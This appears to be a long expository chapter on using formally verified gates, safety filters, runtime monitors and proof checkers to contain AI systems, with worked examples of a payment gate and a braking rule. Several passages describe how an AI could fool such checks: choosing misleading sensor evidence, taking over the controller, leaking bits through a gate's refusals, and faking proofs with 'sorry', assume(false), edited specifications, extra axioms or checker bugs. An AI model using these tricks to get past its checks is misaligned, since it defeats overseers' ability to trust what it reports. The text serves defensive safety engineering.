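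For machines that move continuously, engineers often build filters from control barrier functions. Ames and Xu (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use such functions to turn safety into a limit on the actions available at each moment. Let *x* be the machine's state and *u* the action. The designer looks for a function *h* that is negative in every unsafe state, and for which some available action always satisfies

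∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

whenever *h* is at least zero. Here f(x) describes how the state would change without any action, and g(x)u is the effect of the action. The left side is then the rate at which *h* changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and in the simplest case it just multiplies *h* by a positive constant. The inequality lets *h* fall quickly while it is large but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. A machine that starts with *h* at or above zero therefore keeps it there.

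The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the AI proposed. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) writes this as minimising ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to the inequality, where u_nom is the proposed action.

For the car, a suitable *h* is the spare room, d − v²/2b. If the car accelerates at *a*, the spare room changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/b), so the condition becomes

v(1 + a/b) ≤ α(d − v²/2b)

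With α at 10 per second, the inequality permits any acceleration up to 7.5 m/s² at 45 m, where the spare room is 5 m, so the AI's request goes through unchanged. At 42 m the spare room is 2 m and the limit is zero, so the filter makes the car hold its speed. A smaller α makes the filter act earlier and more gently. With α at 1 per second, it would start to reduce the acceleration at 68 m and would not let the car speed up at all at 60 m or closer.

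The inequality has to hold at every instant, but this car's controller acts only ten times a second. With α at 10, the filter would allow full acceleration at 42.805 m, and at the next check the car would have 9 millimetres less than it needs to stop. The braking rule avoids this because it covers the whole interval between checks.

Distance alone does not work as *h*, because the brakes affect it only by changing the car's speed. The rate at which the distance shrinks at a given moment does not depend on the acceleration, so the inequality would give the filter nothing to adjust. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) discusses this problem, which can arise even when the machine's power is unlimited.

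A filter can also fail because the machine's power is limited. If the designer's *h* assumes brakes of 8 m/s² and the car has 5, the car will sooner or later reach a state where no available action meets the filter's condition. For machines with linear equations of motion, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the states in which such an action is certain to exist. Jäger and colleagues also list as drawbacks that filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the machine runs, and that they can make it chatter, meaning that the commands flip rapidly back and forth.

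Above all, a filter needs a safe set that somebody has computed. The car's safe set fits in one short formula, but for more complicated machines researchers often train a neural network to serve as *h*. Unless someone verifies this network, it becomes part of the trusted base. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) tried to verify networks for guiding one satellite towards another. Full verification took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons, but had not finished after two hours for one with eight layers of 16.

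Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the network during the flight, and only for states that the satellite could reach soon. The check took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100 available. For the network that had been too hard to verify in full, the program found a fault in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A warning helps only if a fail-safe can still act on it, and the researchers caution that it may come too late near the edge of the safe set.

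### Demanding evidence

Switches and filters have to know where the machine is. The braking rule takes *d* as given, but in a self-driving car an AI may well have estimated *d* from camera images. That AI is then part of the trusted base, so the guarantee depends on a neural network. Checkers offer a way around this by requiring the AI to justify its estimate.

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1997 as a way to run programs from untrusted suppliers. The receiving computer sets a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver works out for itself what the proof must establish, then checks the proof with a small proof checker. If someone alters the program in transit, the receiver rejects it unless the proof still shows that the altered program obeys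 the policy.

No one can prove from first principles that a road is clear, so a car has to rely on sensor readings. *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars* (Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues, 2019) proposes a checker, called an interlock, that uses these readings. In its example, a car is driving at 10 m/s, 100 m behind another car. Before speeding up to 20 m/s, the car's main software sends the interlock a speed reading and a few LiDAR points, each with a time stamp and a digital signature from the unit that measured it. The interlock checks that the readings are recent and genuine, that they support the claimed distance, and that the car could still stop in time. Braking at 5 m/s², the car would need 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the interlock allows it to speed up. If any check fails, the interlock applies the brakes.

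Under the braking rule, when the car is 45 m from the obstacle, the interlock lets it accelerate if the AI sends signed readings that show at least 42.8 m of clear road. If the AI sends nothing, or sends poor evidence, the interlock brakes, even though accelerating would have been safe. At 42 m from the obstacle, accurate readings cannot show 42.8 m of clear road, so the interlock brakes. With a checker, the AI has to find an acceptable alternative itself. Here it could have proposed to hold its speed and sent evidence of 42 m of clear road.

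Jackson and colleagues (2021) explain why a simpler monitor with its own sensors would be inadequate. They want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, catches real dangers, and does not brake unnecessarily. These aims conflict in snow, because snowflakes reflect laser light. A crude monitor that detects a motorcycle may also brake for a flurry, and one sophisticated enough to tell them apart may be too complicated to verify.

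In this design, the main software decides which points are snow and leaves them out. The monitor then checks that the remaining points all lie beyond the stopping distance, reach from edge to edge of the lane, and have only small gaps between them. Any obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would have blocked some of these points. If the software mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out its points, the remaining points have too large a gap and the monitor rejects them.

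The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted the evidence despite the confetti and rejected it when the software had wrongly filtered out the cables. The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the software that prepares the evidence has 2,162. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since 2,064 of those lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, although a monitor that filtered snow itself would presumably need something like them. The researchers proved by hand that the code makes the three checks. They used a computer to check the other half of the argument, that passing the checks rules out an obstacle, for up to 100 points.

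The guarantee covers only obstacles that exceed the permitted gaps in both directions, so a tall thin pole could escape notice. The monitor also can't tell a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size. The main software selects the evidence, so it could in principle select misleading evidence. The 2019 paper gives the example of a trailer loaded with pipes, where laser beams that pass through the pipes make the trailer seem further away than it is. Jackson and colleagues thought that an attacker could gain little from this. That seems reasonable for ordinary software on an ordinary road, but less so for a capable AI that is looking for such chances. The later requirement of closely spaced points helps, because a few beams that happen to pass through gaps are no longer enough to mislead the monitor.

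A checker needs evidence that not every AI can supply. Jackson and colleagues doubted that any selection of a camera's pixels could convincingly show that a road is clear, and their later design for checking lane markings from camera images had not been verified. A network that turns sensor readings directly into steering commands may have no intermediate claims to support with evidence. An AI that can't supply evidence could still drive under a switch or a filter if the car had some other trustworthy way to measure distance.

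### Doing without the AI at run time

A replacement uses no AI while the machine runs. For the car, it could be a cruise control that accelerates when the braking rule permits and brakes when it doesn't. The thermostat and the railway signals are also replacements. People still have to trust the measurements, the model and the specification.

A program that replaces the AI is harder to build because it must do the whole job. Engineers can compute some controllers directly from a specification and a model of the surroundings, which is called correct-by-construction synthesis. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that this requires a faithful and precise model, which is difficult to obtain and takes a lot of computation to use. A shield can use a much coarser model because it needs only the parts that affect safety. The braking rule doesn't cover lanes, junctions or passengers' dislike of hard stops.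 A shielded AI can learn about these from experience, but engineers building a replacement must specify them all.

AI can still help to write the program. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda by 14 researchers. It proposes that large AIs draft specifications and models of the surroundings, with independent checks wherever correctness can be stated formally. The proposal would not replace AI entirely. Large AIs would still interpret sensor data and help to plan, but they would not directly control the machine. A learned controller would drive it under a Simplex switch. Researchers have also tried to extract short programs from trained networks. How much of a capable AI's work such programs can take over is a question for later.

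## Which properties such a program can guarantee

The controllers described so far all enforce bans. The payment gate never lets the total pass 100 dollars, and the braking rule never lets the car lose the distance it needs to stop. People also want a lift to come when they call it and a payment agent to keep the account password secret. Whether a program can guarantee these properties depends on their logical form.

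### Bans and promises

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties that people prove about programs into two classes. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. For a lift, "the doors never open between floors" is a safety property and "the lift eventually answers every call" is a liveness property. The equivalents for a payment system are "the total never exceeds 100 dollars" and "the system eventually pays every invoice".

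*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines safety and liveness. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of runs. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P begins with a finite sequence of states that cannot be extended to a run in P. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to a run in P.

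"The lift doors never open between floors" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. "The lift eventually answers every call" is a weak guarantee, because however long a caller has waited, the lift may still come. Adding a time limit, as in "the lift answers every call within five minutes", makes the guarantee stronger and turns it into a safety property, because a violation is definite once five minutes pass without an answer.

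Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of this kind is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the system pays each invoice exactly once" combines the safety property that it never pays an invoice twice with the liveness property that it eventually pays each one.

The two classes need different proofs. An invariant establishes a safety property, as with the payment gate. For a liveness property, one looks for a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Suppose a lift always travels to the end of the shaft before it turns round. The number of floors left before it reaches a given caller drops by one with each floor it passes and cannot go below zero, so the lift must arrive.

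That proof fails if an AI decides where the lift goes. The AI might send it back and forth between the first and second floors forever while someone waits on the ninth. Each move is harmless, and a gate that blocked them would only stop the lift. A controller could take over after, say, twenty floors and fetch the caller itself, but it would then be temporarily doing the AI's job. In general, a theorem that covers every possible AI also covers an AI that does nothing, so it can guarantee a property only if the controller can ensure that property without the AI's help.

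### What a gate can enforce by refusing

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of programs that watch another program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems work this way. Such a program sees one run, up to the present step. It knows nothing about what the other program will do next, or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider derives three conditions that any rule it enforces must meet:

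1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. If a run has broken the rule, nothing later can make up for it. The watched program might stop at any moment, so the watcher can't let a violation through in the hope that a later step will repair it.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Together these conditions describe safety properties, so no program of this kind can enforce anything else exactly. Schneider's example is a seller who takes a customer's money. Once the customer has paid, a watcher can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing.

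The payment gate is slightly different because it blocks a payment and lets the AI try something else. Schneider shows that allowing another attempt does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

A watcher can enforce many useful rules for AI agents. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The watcher needs only two states. In the first it permits everything, and once the program reads a file, it moves to the second and blocks all sending. The rule is crude, because an agent that has read a single harmless file can no longer send anything, but an AI cannot get around it by persuasion. Several such watchers can run side by side and enforce all of their rules at once.

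A watcher still can't enforce some safety properties by halting the program. Suppose the rule is that no user waits more than ten seconds for a shared printer. The watcher can detect the moment a violation occurs, but it can't prevent the violation by halting the program, because the clock keeps running. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, halting the program would also stop the count. The watcher could then enforce the rule, but the user could still wait longer than ten seconds. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine Schneider's theory to address this by separating events a watcher can prevent from those it can only observe.

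"The car never hits the obstacle" is a safety property, but once a moving car is one metre from the obstacle, refusing a command can't prevent a collision. The braking rule therefore enforces a stricter property, that the car always has room to stop. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter property always enforces the original one too, but also rules out some runs that would have been harmless.

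### Holding actions back

A watcher can enforce more rules if it can hold actions back and release them later. Suppose an agent moves 40 dollars from a savings account to a rent account in two steps, a withdrawal and then a deposit. The rule is that no money may leave one account without arriving in the other, so the withdrawal breaks the rule until the deposit is made. A watcher that can only halt the agent has to refuse the withdrawal, because the agent might stop there, and so it blocks every transfer.

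Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study a more powerful watcher, called an edit automaton, that can suppress the agent's actions and insert actions of its own. In the example, the edit automaton reports to the agent that the withdrawal went through, but holds it back until the agent proposes the deposit, then carries out both. If the deposit never comes, no money moves. Databases have long handled transactions in a similar way.

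Ligatti and colleagues require that whatever a watcher lets through obeys the rule, and that a run that already obeys the rule comes out with its meaning unchanged. The second requirement rules out blocking everything. They then prove that an edit automaton can enforce any rule that meets three conditions: a program can decide whether a finite run obeys it, doing nothing obeys it, and an endless run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Whenever the run so far obeys the rule, the watcher can release whatever it has been holding.

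This class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "if the agent does anything, it eventually performs an audit". The watcher enforces this one by holding back every action until the agent asks for the audit. An agent that never asks can keep proposing actions, but none of them takes effect. This makes the audit a condition for acting, which is probably what people wanted from many business rules anyway.

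Even a watcher that can hold actions back cannot guarantee some properties, such as "the agent eventually closes every file it opens". An agent could open a second file before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on without end. It would close every file, but at least one would always be open, so the watcher could never release the actions it has held.

The more practical limit is that some actions do nothing useful until they reach the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A watcher can't pretend to send a message and see how the program handles the answer before deciding whether to allow the message, because no answer comes until the message is sent. In much of its work, an AI agent reads the result of one action before choosing the next, so holding actions back suits a batch of file edits better than a negotiation with a supplier. The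 watcher may also be unable to insert an action, for instance because it lacks a secret key the action requires.

### Why secrets are harder

Suppose a program stores a secret bit and may print 0, 1 or the secret. If it prints 1, an observer cannot tell whether the secret is 1, because the program could have printed 1 either way. A second program always prints the secret. It leaks the secret, but each of its runs is also a possible run of the first program, so inspecting any one of those runs cannot show which program produced it.

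Clarkson and Schneider (2009) use this example in *Hyperproperties* to show that secrecy is a property of a system's whole set of possible runs, which they call a hyperproperty. The best-known hyperproperty is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see. A requirement on an average can also be a hyperproperty. If the mean response time over all runs must be below one second, whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are.

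Engineers often begin with a loose description of a program and narrow its choices step by step. Narrowing can never break a safety property, because it only removes runs. But it can break secrecy, as it does in the example, where the second program is just the first with its choices narrowed.

Watching more runs helps only a little, as *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) explains. Suppose the rule is that a certain event must occur at the same moments in every run. Two runs that disagree refute it, but no number of agreeing runs can confirm it, because the next might differ. If the rule is that every run must be matched by a different run, observation can't even refute it, because the matching run may not have appeared yet. To address this, the paper combines observation with an analysis of the program's code.

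Given the program's code, we can prove that its replies don't reveal a secret. Clarkson and Schneider describe self-composition, a method that turns a comparison between two runs into an ordinary safety property of two copies of the program. Suppose the payment gate holds the account password, uses it inside `pay`, and tells the AI only whether it admitted or refused each payment. These replies must reveal nothing about the password. To prove this, we consider two copies of the gate that have different passwords but receive the same sequence of proposals. The invariant is that `spent` has the same value in both copies. It starts at 0 in both. If it is equal before a round, both copies apply the same test to the same numbers, so they give the same reply and change `spent` by the same amount. The replies are therefore identical whatever the passwords are, provided that `pay` itself sends nothing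 back to the AI.

For systems with finitely many states, a computer can in principle decide such questions without human help. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys how much computation this takes. Checking that all pairs of runs look alike takes comparatively little. Checking that every run has a matching partner takes more, and each further switch between "for every run" and "there is a run" makes the amount exponentially larger.

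The proof about the gate does not show that the AI keeps a secret. It covers a few lines of code, and nobody can analyze billions of weights in the same way. Once the AI has read a confidential file, determining whether its next message depends on that file requires knowing what it would have written if it had not read the file. The gate can only enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the AI to send messages after it reads the file.

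*Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) mentions another option, secure multi-execution. The computer runs the same program several times at different security levels, and the copy that produces the public output never receives the secrets. For an AI agent, a second copy that had not seen the confidential file would write all the outgoing messages. It could not leak the file, but it also could not answer a question about the file from someone entitled to know.

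A gate can meet its specification and still let agents pass secrets. Suppose two agents share the budget of 100 dollars and are not supposed to communicate. The first spends either nothing or 60 dollars, and the second then proposes a payment of 50. If the gate refuses, the second agent knows that the first has spent the 60 dollars. One bit of information has passed between them, although the gate kept the total within 100 dollars.

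### The objection from Rice's theorem

Sceptics sometimes argue that computability theory rules the project out. Under Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose an algorithm could always determine whether a program will ever spend more than 100 dollars. Take any program Q that spends nothing, and write a new program that runs Q and then spends 101 dollars. The new program spends more than 100 dollars if and only if Q finishes. The algorithm could therefore determine, for every such Q, whether it finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

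McCann (2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI agents. In nearly all deployed systems, people define what the agent can do separately from what its rules cover, so some abilities have no rules and some rules concern abilities the agent does not have. The theorem implies that no algorithm can find these mismatches in general.

As with the halting problem, the theorem still allows engineers to verify a program they designed to be verified. The analyser need not reach a verdict every time. It may answer "secure", "insecure" or "uncertain, please improve the program", according to a reply to the forum post *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*. Engineers who get the third answer rewrite their program until the proof succeeds.

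Engineers can also make the AI responsible for proving safety, much as proof-carrying code makes a program's supplier responsible. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, proposes requiring an agent to supply a formal proof that its planned actions are safe before carrying them out. The article compares this with Java, which inspects a program's code before running it. If the AI can't find a proof, the gate blocks the plan, even if the plan is harmless.

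A gate that checks actions one at a time does not need to predict what a program will do. No algorithm can always determine in advance whether the program built from Q will overspend, but if the program requests the 101 dollars, the payment gate only has to compare two numbers and refuse the request. Ligatti and colleagues cite a result by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett that analysis before a program runs can enforce only the properties that an algorithm can decide, while a runtime monitor that also has the program's text can enforce strictly more.

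The objection becomes strong again when one action triggers many others that don't pass through the gate. If an AI asks to install a program on a distant server, the gate has to evaluate everything that program might do there. It can require a proof, refuse the request, or allow the installation only if the new program also acts through a gate. Rice's theorem is also a serious obstacle to certifying every version of an AI that keeps changing.

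### Taking over the controller

A capable AI might attack the controller itself. Ordinary software has many vulnerabilities. In a buffer overflow, for example, an input runs past the memory set aside for it and overwrites neighbouring memory. If that memory holds instructions, the attacker has replaced part of the program. Attackers invent new methods as engineers block the known ones, so a specification that had to list every attack would never be complete.

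Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who works on formal verification, argued in 2026 that no such list is necessary. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any specification that forbids at least one behaviour that the computer could produce. Call this behaviour BAD.
2. Suppose some input would let an attacker run code of their own choosing inside the program.
3. The attacker could then send code that does BAD, and the program would violate its specification.
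4. But the proof shows that no input leads to a violation. So no input gives the attacker that power.

Proving even a very weak specification can rule out attacks that the specification doesn't mention. Chlipala's example is an online service that adds positive numbers, and its specification requires only that the outputs be positive. An attacker who could run arbitrary code in the service could make it output zero, so the proof rules out every such attack, including those that use methods nobody has invented yet. Likewise, an AI that could run its own code inside the payment gate could pay out 101 dollars, so the proof that the total stays within 100 dollars also proves that the AI cannot run its own code there.

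This seems a real advantage against an adversary who may be cleverer than the gate's designers, but it depends on how much of the underlying system the proof covers. If the model leaves out how the computer stores a list, for example, the proof cannot rule out a buffer overflow. In *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility*, Chlipala favours verifying all the layers of a system together. A mistaken specification can then do damage only at the top, where people state what they want, or at the bottom, where they describe what the hardware does.

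Proofs about a program often don't cover how long it takes to run on the hardware. Suppose a program checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with a correct first character takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who measures the time can find the password character by character. This can happen even if the program meets a perfect specification of its outputs. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* lists such side channels, along with mismatches between the specification and the world, among the ways a system can still fail after a proof. The post recommends treating formal verification as one layer of defence among several.

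The argument also doesn't cover behaviour that the specification leaves free. It rules out an attacker who can do anything, but not necessarily one who can do only a little. Suppose a flaw in the payment gate lets the AI change the recipient of a payment and nothing else. The AI still can't pay out 101 dollars, so the specification holds, but it can send all 100 to an accomplice. Chlipala argues that if stored data is tampered with, either the data did not matter or the tampering would lead to a violation. That is true only if "matter" means "matter to the specification", and in this example the recipient matters to the account's owner even though the specification doesn't restrict it.

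Chlipala accepts that people will probably give a superintelligent AI too much freedom for any concise specification to cover.

### Where common properties fall

The table separates example properties that a gate can enforce on any AI from those that a proof can establish only for the controller's own code. The entries assume that the model is accurate and that the AI cannot bypass the controller.

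| Property | What can guarantee it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments never exceed 100 dollars in total | Gate | Refusing a payment leaves the total unchanged |
| The agent sends nothing after it reads a private file | Gate | The gate needs to remember only whether the agent has read one |
| The car never hits a stationary obstacle | Gate with a fallback | The gate enforces the stricter rule that the car always has room to stop |
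| No withdrawal takes effect without its deposit | Gate that can hold actions back | The gate releases both together or neither |
| The gate answers every proposal | Proof about the controller only | Each round of its loop has a fixed number of steps |
| The gate's replies reveal nothing about the password | Proof about the controller only | The proof compares two copies of the gate's code |
| No input lets the AI run its own code inside the gate | Proof about the controller only | Such code could break the specification |
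| The AI eventually pays every invoice | Neither | Refusing actions cannot make the AI act |
| The AI's messages do not depend on a secret it has read | Neither | The property compares runs of the AI; a gate can only ban the messages |
| An outside bank confirms each payment within five seconds | Neither | The controller can stop neither the clock nor the bank |
| The AI never deceives anyone | Neither | Nobody has a precise statement of deception for a program to check |

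## Proving the program correct, and who may write the proof

A gate can guarantee a property only if its code enforces that property, which is premise 2 of the argument. For the self-driving car, showing this takes one proof that the braking rule works and further proofs that the car's computer follows the rule. Such work used to take experts years. AIs now do much of it, so people have to decide whether to believe proofs written by the kind of system the controller is meant to contain.

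### Why the braking rule works

Let *x* be the car's position, *v* its speed and *m* the position of the obstacle. The car can brake at *b*, accelerate at up to *A*, and checks the rule every *ε* seconds. The invariant is

x + v²/2b ≤ m

The left side is the car's stopping point, where it would come to rest if it braked now. The invariant means that the car can still stop at or before the obstacle. Since v²/2b is never negative, the invariant also implies that *x* is at most *m*, so the car has not hit the obstacle.

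While the car brakes, its position *x* grows at the rate *v* and its speed falls at the rate *b*. The remaining stopping distance, v²/2b, therefore changes at the rate 2v(−b)/2b = −v. The two changes cancel, so the stopping point stays where it is. For example, a car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² has a stopping point 40 m ahead. One second later it has covered 17.5 m and slowed to 15 m/s, from which it needs another 22.5 m to stop, for the same total of 40 m.

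Now suppose the car accelerates at *A* for a time *t*. It covers vt + At²/2 and reaches the speed v + At. From that speed, its braking distance is

(v + At)²/2b = v²/2b + (A/b)(vt + At²/2)

The stopping point has therefore moved forward by (1 + A/b)(vt + At²/2). This grows with t, so within one cycle it is at most (1 + A/b)(εv + Aε²/2), which is the margin the braking rule adds to v²/2b (2.81 m in the earlier example). If the test passes, the stopping point remains no further than the obstacle up to and including the next check. If the test fails, the car brakes and the stopping point doesn't move. Both cases preserve the invariant, so it always holds.

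The AI may also request an acceleration *a* between full braking and full acceleration. The stopping point then moves forward at v(1 + a/b), which is never faster than under full acceleration from the same start. The same test therefore covers every request in that range, whatever the AI's reasons for making it.

Engineers can check this proof with KeYmaera X, the prover used for several of the car and train controllers described earlier. The braking step compares rates of change instead of solving the equations of motion, which helps when those equations have no simple solution. *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) describes this method as a continuous version of induction. It lists proofs, made with the same family of tools, for a European train control protocol, a roundabout maneuver that aircraft use to avoid each other, and an airborne collision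 avoidance system.

### From the formula to the chip

The theorem is about a few formulas, but the car runs machine code. A programmer writes code from the formulas, a compiler translates it, and a processor runs it, perhaps under an operating system. Any of these that has not been verified becomes part of the trusted base.

The programmer may copy the formula wrongly, as in Platzer's printed test, where a sign is reversed. Even if the copy is correct, the proof is about exact real numbers, and computers round. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that run-time checks derived from such proofs therefore can't run on a real machine without changes.

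VeriPhy, which Bohrer and colleagues published in 2018, closes this gap automatically. It takes a verified model of a controller and its surroundings and produces machine code, with a proof that each step preserves the safety result. To handle rounding, it replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and accepts an action only if the test passes for every value between them. If the bounds on the car's speed are 20.0 and 20.1 m/s, the braking rule requires 43.23 m instead of 42.81 m. Rounding therefore increases the required distance but can't cause a crash. VeriPhy relies on three different provers, all in its trusted base, although Bohrer and colleagues used one of them to check the logic of another.

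Compilers are large programs with faults of their own. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked its AI to prove that programs in the safe part of the Rust language never touch invalid memory. The AI found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after the computer has freed it, because of a flaw that had been in the compiler for more than seven years. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. The same project also found over 100 flaws in the part of Linux that inspects small programs before the kernel runs them, which is effectively a gate that nobody had proved correct.

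One remedy is to verify the compiler. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves only as the source program allows. The proof took six person-years to write and is 100,000 lines long, about eight times the length of the compiler.

Another remedy is to prove the theorem directly about the machine code. The proof then holds however the code was produced, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. In research notes from the security firm zkSecurity, AI agents write both the machine instructions and a proof about them, without using a higher-level language.

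Most programs also depend on an operating system, whose kernel can overwrite any program's memory. An AI agent's programs may run on the same computer as the gate that limits them, so a kernel flaw could let them reset `spent` to zero. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof, completed in 2009, is about 200,000 lines long, and the whole project took about 22 person-years. That first proof covered only the C code and assumed that the compiler and several hundred lines of assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled code.

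*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves a theorem directly about the machine code of xv6, a kernel that MIT uses for teaching. The theorem covers eight processor cores running at once, interrupts, and power failures at any moment. It implies that no ordinary program can corrupt the kernel's memory. It also implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can respond on the screen only with "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages.

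These are safety properties, so a kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich answer that anyone can run the system and see it print. A more serious omission for AI agents is that the proof doesn't rule out one program's data leaking to another. The absence of such leaks is a hyperproperty, which needs a different kind of proof. Still, xv6 was not designed for verification, and the proof required fixing 11 bugs and making a few other small changes, so the usual advice to verify only programs designed for it may be getting less strict.

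A simple controller can run without an operating system. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) built a controller that switches a light bulb on and off in response to network messages. One theorem covers the program, its compiler and the processor design. They explain that bugs often arise where two layers meet, because the developers of each made slightly different assumptions. When the proofs for both layers must use the same description of the boundary, such a mismatch prevents the combined proof from being completed.

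The second MIT controller opens a garage door for anyone who sends a correctly signed message. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) proved it correct from the mathematics of its cryptography down to its machine code, but their proof does not cover the processor. They judge a verification partly by its "stack height", the number of layers proved as a whole, and partly by how little of the proof tools' own code people have to trust.

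The table shows what people must trust depending on where the proof stops. In every case they must also trust the proof checker, the specification and the model.

| Where the proof stops | What joins the trusted base |
|---|---|
| The formulas | The translation into code, rounding, and everything in the rows below |
| The source code | The compiler, and everything in the rows below |
| The program's machine code | The operating system if there is one, the written description of the processor's instructions, and the row below |
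| The processor's design | The tools that turn the design into a chip, and the chip |

A company could truthfully call its controller "formally verified" based on any row of the table. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, objects that people use the phrase to mean many different things, and is not reassured to hear that someone has formally verified a system. That seems right until we know which theorem they proved and which layer it covers.

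### Why the author of a proof needs no trust

A proof checker confirms every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter whether the proof's author is honest or competent. Readers have to trust the checker instead, and it can be very small. Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has essentially one rule, substitution. Each step names an earlier statement and what to put in place of its variables. The checker makes the substitutions and compares the result, symbol by symbol, with what the next step requires. One Metamath checker is about 350 lines of Python, which a programmer can read in an afternoon.

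A proof can be far longer than the statement it proves. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one sentence, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how an AI, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote a complete proof of it in 13 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second without stopping would need five months to finish, but nobody has to read the proof because the checker verifies it.

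An AI can therefore be the author even if nobody trusts it, but people must make sure that the checker has checked the right thing. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, asked AIs to write programs together with proofs, and collected the ways in which an AI might cheat:

- It leaves a step unfinished. Provers let authors mark a gap and come back to it, and in Lean the mark is the word `sorry`. A script can search for such marks and reject the proof.
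- It assumes something false, from which anything follows. In Dafny, the line `assume(false)` is enough.
- It changes the theorem. If the specification becomes "the result is true", every program meets it. The remedy is to keep the specification where the AI can't edit it.
- It opens a comment before the specification and closes it afterwards, so that the checker skips everything in between. Bursuc and colleagues expected this trick but never saw it.

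Axioms need similar care. According to a review of a large Lean proof by the Ethereum Foundation, an axiom is a statement the checker accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. An AI could add a fourth, such as "the total never exceeds 100 dollars", and then prove the gate correct in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reviewer only has to look for additions to the standard three.

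The checking software can also be at fault. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof, a few lines long, that Lean displayed as correct. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, not in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks the steps. But Ilunga found it while using an AI to review code, which should worry anyone who plans to accept proofs from AIs. An AI that tries thousands of proofs until one passes is also searching for flaws in the checker, whether or not it intends to. If its training rewards accepted proofs, a false proof that passes is rewarded as much as a true one.

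People can make this search much harder by having the finished proof written out in its most basic steps and sent to several small checkers by different programmers, on a computer that the AI can't reach. A false proof would then pass only if every checker had a flaw that let through the same false theorem. Several checkers are better than several AI overseers because people can read 350 lines of code and even verify them.

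Letting the AI write the program as well as the proof is riskier than letting it write only the proof. The payment gate's specification limits only the total. A human programmer would naturally send each payment to the recipient on the invoice, but an AI with bad aims could write a gate that pays an accomplice, or one that leaks the password through the timing of its replies, and the proof would still be valid. If the author is untrusted, the specification has to cover everything that matters, including what a decent programmer would do without being told. For a six-line gate, the simplest precaution is for a person to write the code and the AI to write only the proof.

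### How cheap proofs have become

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine AIs more than 10,000 specifications and usually allowed five attempts at each, showing the AI the checker's error messages after a failed attempt. Between them, the AIs solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. The best single AI in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. In a sample of the successes, about a quarter of the specifications were too weak or badly translated.

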